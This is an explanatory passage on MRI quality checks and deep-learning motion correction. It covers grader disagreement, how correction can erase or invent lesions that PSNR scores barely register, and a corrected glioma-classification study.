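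These figures do not show how often the network would flag a working coil. But a fault lasts until someone repairs it, so a hospital can wait for several flags from the same coil before acting. If the network wrongly flagged 8 percent of images from working coils, and its errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly flagging three patients in a row would be about 1 in 2,000. The errors may not be independent, though, because the same scan settings could mislead the network each time.

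The results also do not show whether lesions affect the network. A small lesion is unlikely to resemble the broad shadow of a coil fault, but a large abnormality might.

### Why human labels limit the check

Most motion detectors learn from human grades, and graders often disagree. In the Danish stroke study, agreement between the two readers was fair, with a kappa of 0.36. Both saw motion in 57 scans, and only one did in another 134. If the 134 were split evenly between the readers, each marked 124 scans, including the 57 they agreed on. A program that copied one reader perfectly would then have a sensitivity of 46 percent when judged against the other.

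Markale and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having four readers grade every slice and taking the median. The preprint had relied on one supervised student, who marked bright artifacts in 19.3 percent of the 11,806 slices. With four readers, the share fell to 15.0 percent, a net change of about 500 slices from "artifact" to "no artifact" in the same images. One of the four readers still showed only fair agreement with the others on bright artifacts.

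Simulation avoids disagreement between human graders, because the program that adds an artifact records exactly what it added. In *Improving Quality Control of MRI Images Using Synthetic Motion Data*, Bricout, Cho and colleagues trained a quality-check model on simulated motion, then adjusted it with a smaller number of human grades. They report that this made the model more accurate. However, someone still has to decide how much motion is acceptable.

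A more direct approach would be to label each scan by whether the lesion model read it correctly, so that the quality check learns to predict the model's errors, whatever their cause. Developers would need a reliable diagnosis for every training patient and would have to repeat the work whenever the lesion model changed, but the check might catch more errors. In the Danish study, 62 of the tool's 104 errors on bleeding occurred in scans where neither reader saw motion, so even a perfect motion detector would not have flagged them.

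### Scans outside a product's intended use

Manufacturers can limit which patients their software is intended for, but it may still process scans from other patients. MRI Planner, a clinically approved program that turns MRI scans into artificial CT images for planning radiotherapy, is not intended for patients with hip implants. When Kadhim and colleagues gave it a scan in which a metal hip had wiped out the signal, it still produced an image, which showed soft tissue in place of the implant and left out bone.

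The written exclusion was correct, but it could protect patients only if staff noticed the implant and remembered the rule. Staff can find an implant in a patient's records before the scan. Motion is harder to exclude with a written rule because it appears only during the scan, and readers disagree about when it matters. An automatic check could enforce a limit on motion if the manufacturer defined that limit as a score the check can measure.

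### How motion correction works

The goal of correction is a usable scan for every patient. The simplest method is to train a network on pairs of corrupted and clean images until it can turn a corrupted image into a clean one. Once trained, the network needs only the finished image, but nothing forces its output to match what the scanner measured.

Other methods use the raw k-space data. One estimates how far the head had shifted and turned when the scanner collected each group of lines, corrects for that movement and builds a new image. It then repeats these steps with the new image until the result stops changing. This method works better for the head, which moves as a solid object, than for the abdomen, where organs change shape.

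Another approach identifies the damaged lines, discards them and fills the gaps. Many such programs alternate between a network that cleans the image and a step that pulls it back toward the measurements:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2\lambda A^{H}(y-Ax_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $y$ is the measured k-space data, and $A$ calculates the data that the scanner would have recorded from $x_t$. $A^H$ turns the difference between $Ax_t$ and $y$ back into an image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

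### How correction can erase or invent a lesion

The last step keeps the image consistent with the lines the scanner measured, but not with the missing ones. For example, the k-space of a two-voxel image has two values, the sum of the voxels' brightness levels and the difference between them. If a lesion has a brightness of 0.60 and the healthy tissue next to it has 0.50, the sum is 1.10 and the difference is 0.10. If motion ruins the difference, only the sum is left.

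A network that has mostly seen healthy tissue might then return 0.55 for both voxels, which erases the lesion. The sum is still 1.10, so the consistency step doesn't correct the error. Conversely, if both voxels really had a brightness of 0.55, a network that had seen many lesions might return 0.60 and 0.50, creating a false lesion.

The training method affects which error is more likely. A network that minimizes the average squared error learns to return the average of all the images that fit the data. If one in ten of those images contains a lesion with a contrast of 0.10, the average shows it with a contrast of 0.01, and the lesion practically disappears. Generative networks instead produce a single realistic image, which may show a sharp lesion or none at all.

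Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, examined whether researchers would notice such errors. Their review covers 263 studies, mostly of networks that build images from incomplete k-space data to shorten the scan. Many studies judge a network by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely the whole image matches a reference image. Mai and colleagues calculate how much the PSNR changes when a network erases a lesion:

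$$|\Delta\text{PSNR}|=10\log_{10}\big(1+f(r-1)\big)$$

$f$ is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and $r$ is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. An infarct of 100 cubic millimeters is nearly 6 millimeters wide and takes up about 0.00007 of a 1.4-liter brain. Even if the squared error inside it is 100 times that elsewhere, erasing the infarct changes the PSNR by only 0.03 decibels. For a microbleed of 5 cubic millimeters, the change is less than 0.002 decibels, too small to appear in a score with two decimal places.

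Radiologists could notice what the score misses, but only 18 of the 263 studies reported both this kind of score and readers' assessments of the same images. Mai and colleagues counted mostly from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true number is probably higher. They also found no named public dataset that combined raw data with acute strokes or bleeds, the lesions that matter most here.

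The review describes one possible case of a network erasing a lesion, but does not estimate how often this happens. The case was among 66 patients who had both a ten-minute examination and a two-minute one that used machine learning. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of them. In the remaining patient, a tiny spot that could have been a fresh infarct was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also had thicker slices, so the network may not have been responsible.

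Older software can also produce false lesions. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that a standard filter for SWI images can create small dark spots that look like microbleeds.

### Evidence that correction helps

The meta-analysis covers 71 studies of deep learning programs that detect or correct motion, most of which used simulated motion. Corrected images did not score higher in newer studies than in older ones, and the year of publication explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). The methods may still have improved, because the studies simulated motion in different ways and newer ones may have set harder tests. Generative networks can also add false structures or remove real ones, according to the meta-analysis.

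Some evidence comes from patients who really moved. Mai and colleagues describe a study of 28 such scans in which two neuroradiologists, who did not know which images a network had corrected, rated artifacts as significantly milder after correction. But a smoother image is not necessarily more accurate, and they rated artifacts, not lesions.

Researchers have to run a diagnostic model on corrected images to find out whether correction helps it. Nalawade, Yu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Brain tumor IDH, 1p/19q, and MGMT molecular classification using MRI-based deep learning*, with networks that predict three genetic markers of gliomas from T2-weighted scans. They simulated motion in 0 to 100 percent of the k-space lines, trained other networks to remove it, and measured prediction accuracy before and after correction.

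The researchers published corrected figures in *Errata* (2023), a year after reporting that correcting the scans raised accuracy for the IDH marker to 99 percent, higher than on the clean scans. That result was wrong because a programming error had led them to test the networks on patients from the training data.

| Accuracy on clean scans | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| IDH | 97% | 67% |
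| 1p/19q | 93% | 80% |
| MGMT | 95% | 75% |

After correction, motion lowered the accuracy for IDH only once it affected about 80 percent of the lines. Accuracy stayed at 68 percent with up to 65 percent of the lines corrupted and was 63 percent when all of them were. Correcting scans with no added motion raised accuracy from 67 to 69 percent, a gain too small to show that correction improves clean images.

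The study therefore supports only the much weaker conclusion that correction may restore some accuracy after severe simulated motion, in networks that were not very accurate to begin with. Every patient also had a tumor, so the study could not show whether correction erases lesions or creates false ones.

Until a study measures those errors, a hospital that uses correction should keep the original image and run the lesion model on both versions. If a spot appears in only one version, a radiologist can check whether the correction revealed, created or erased it.
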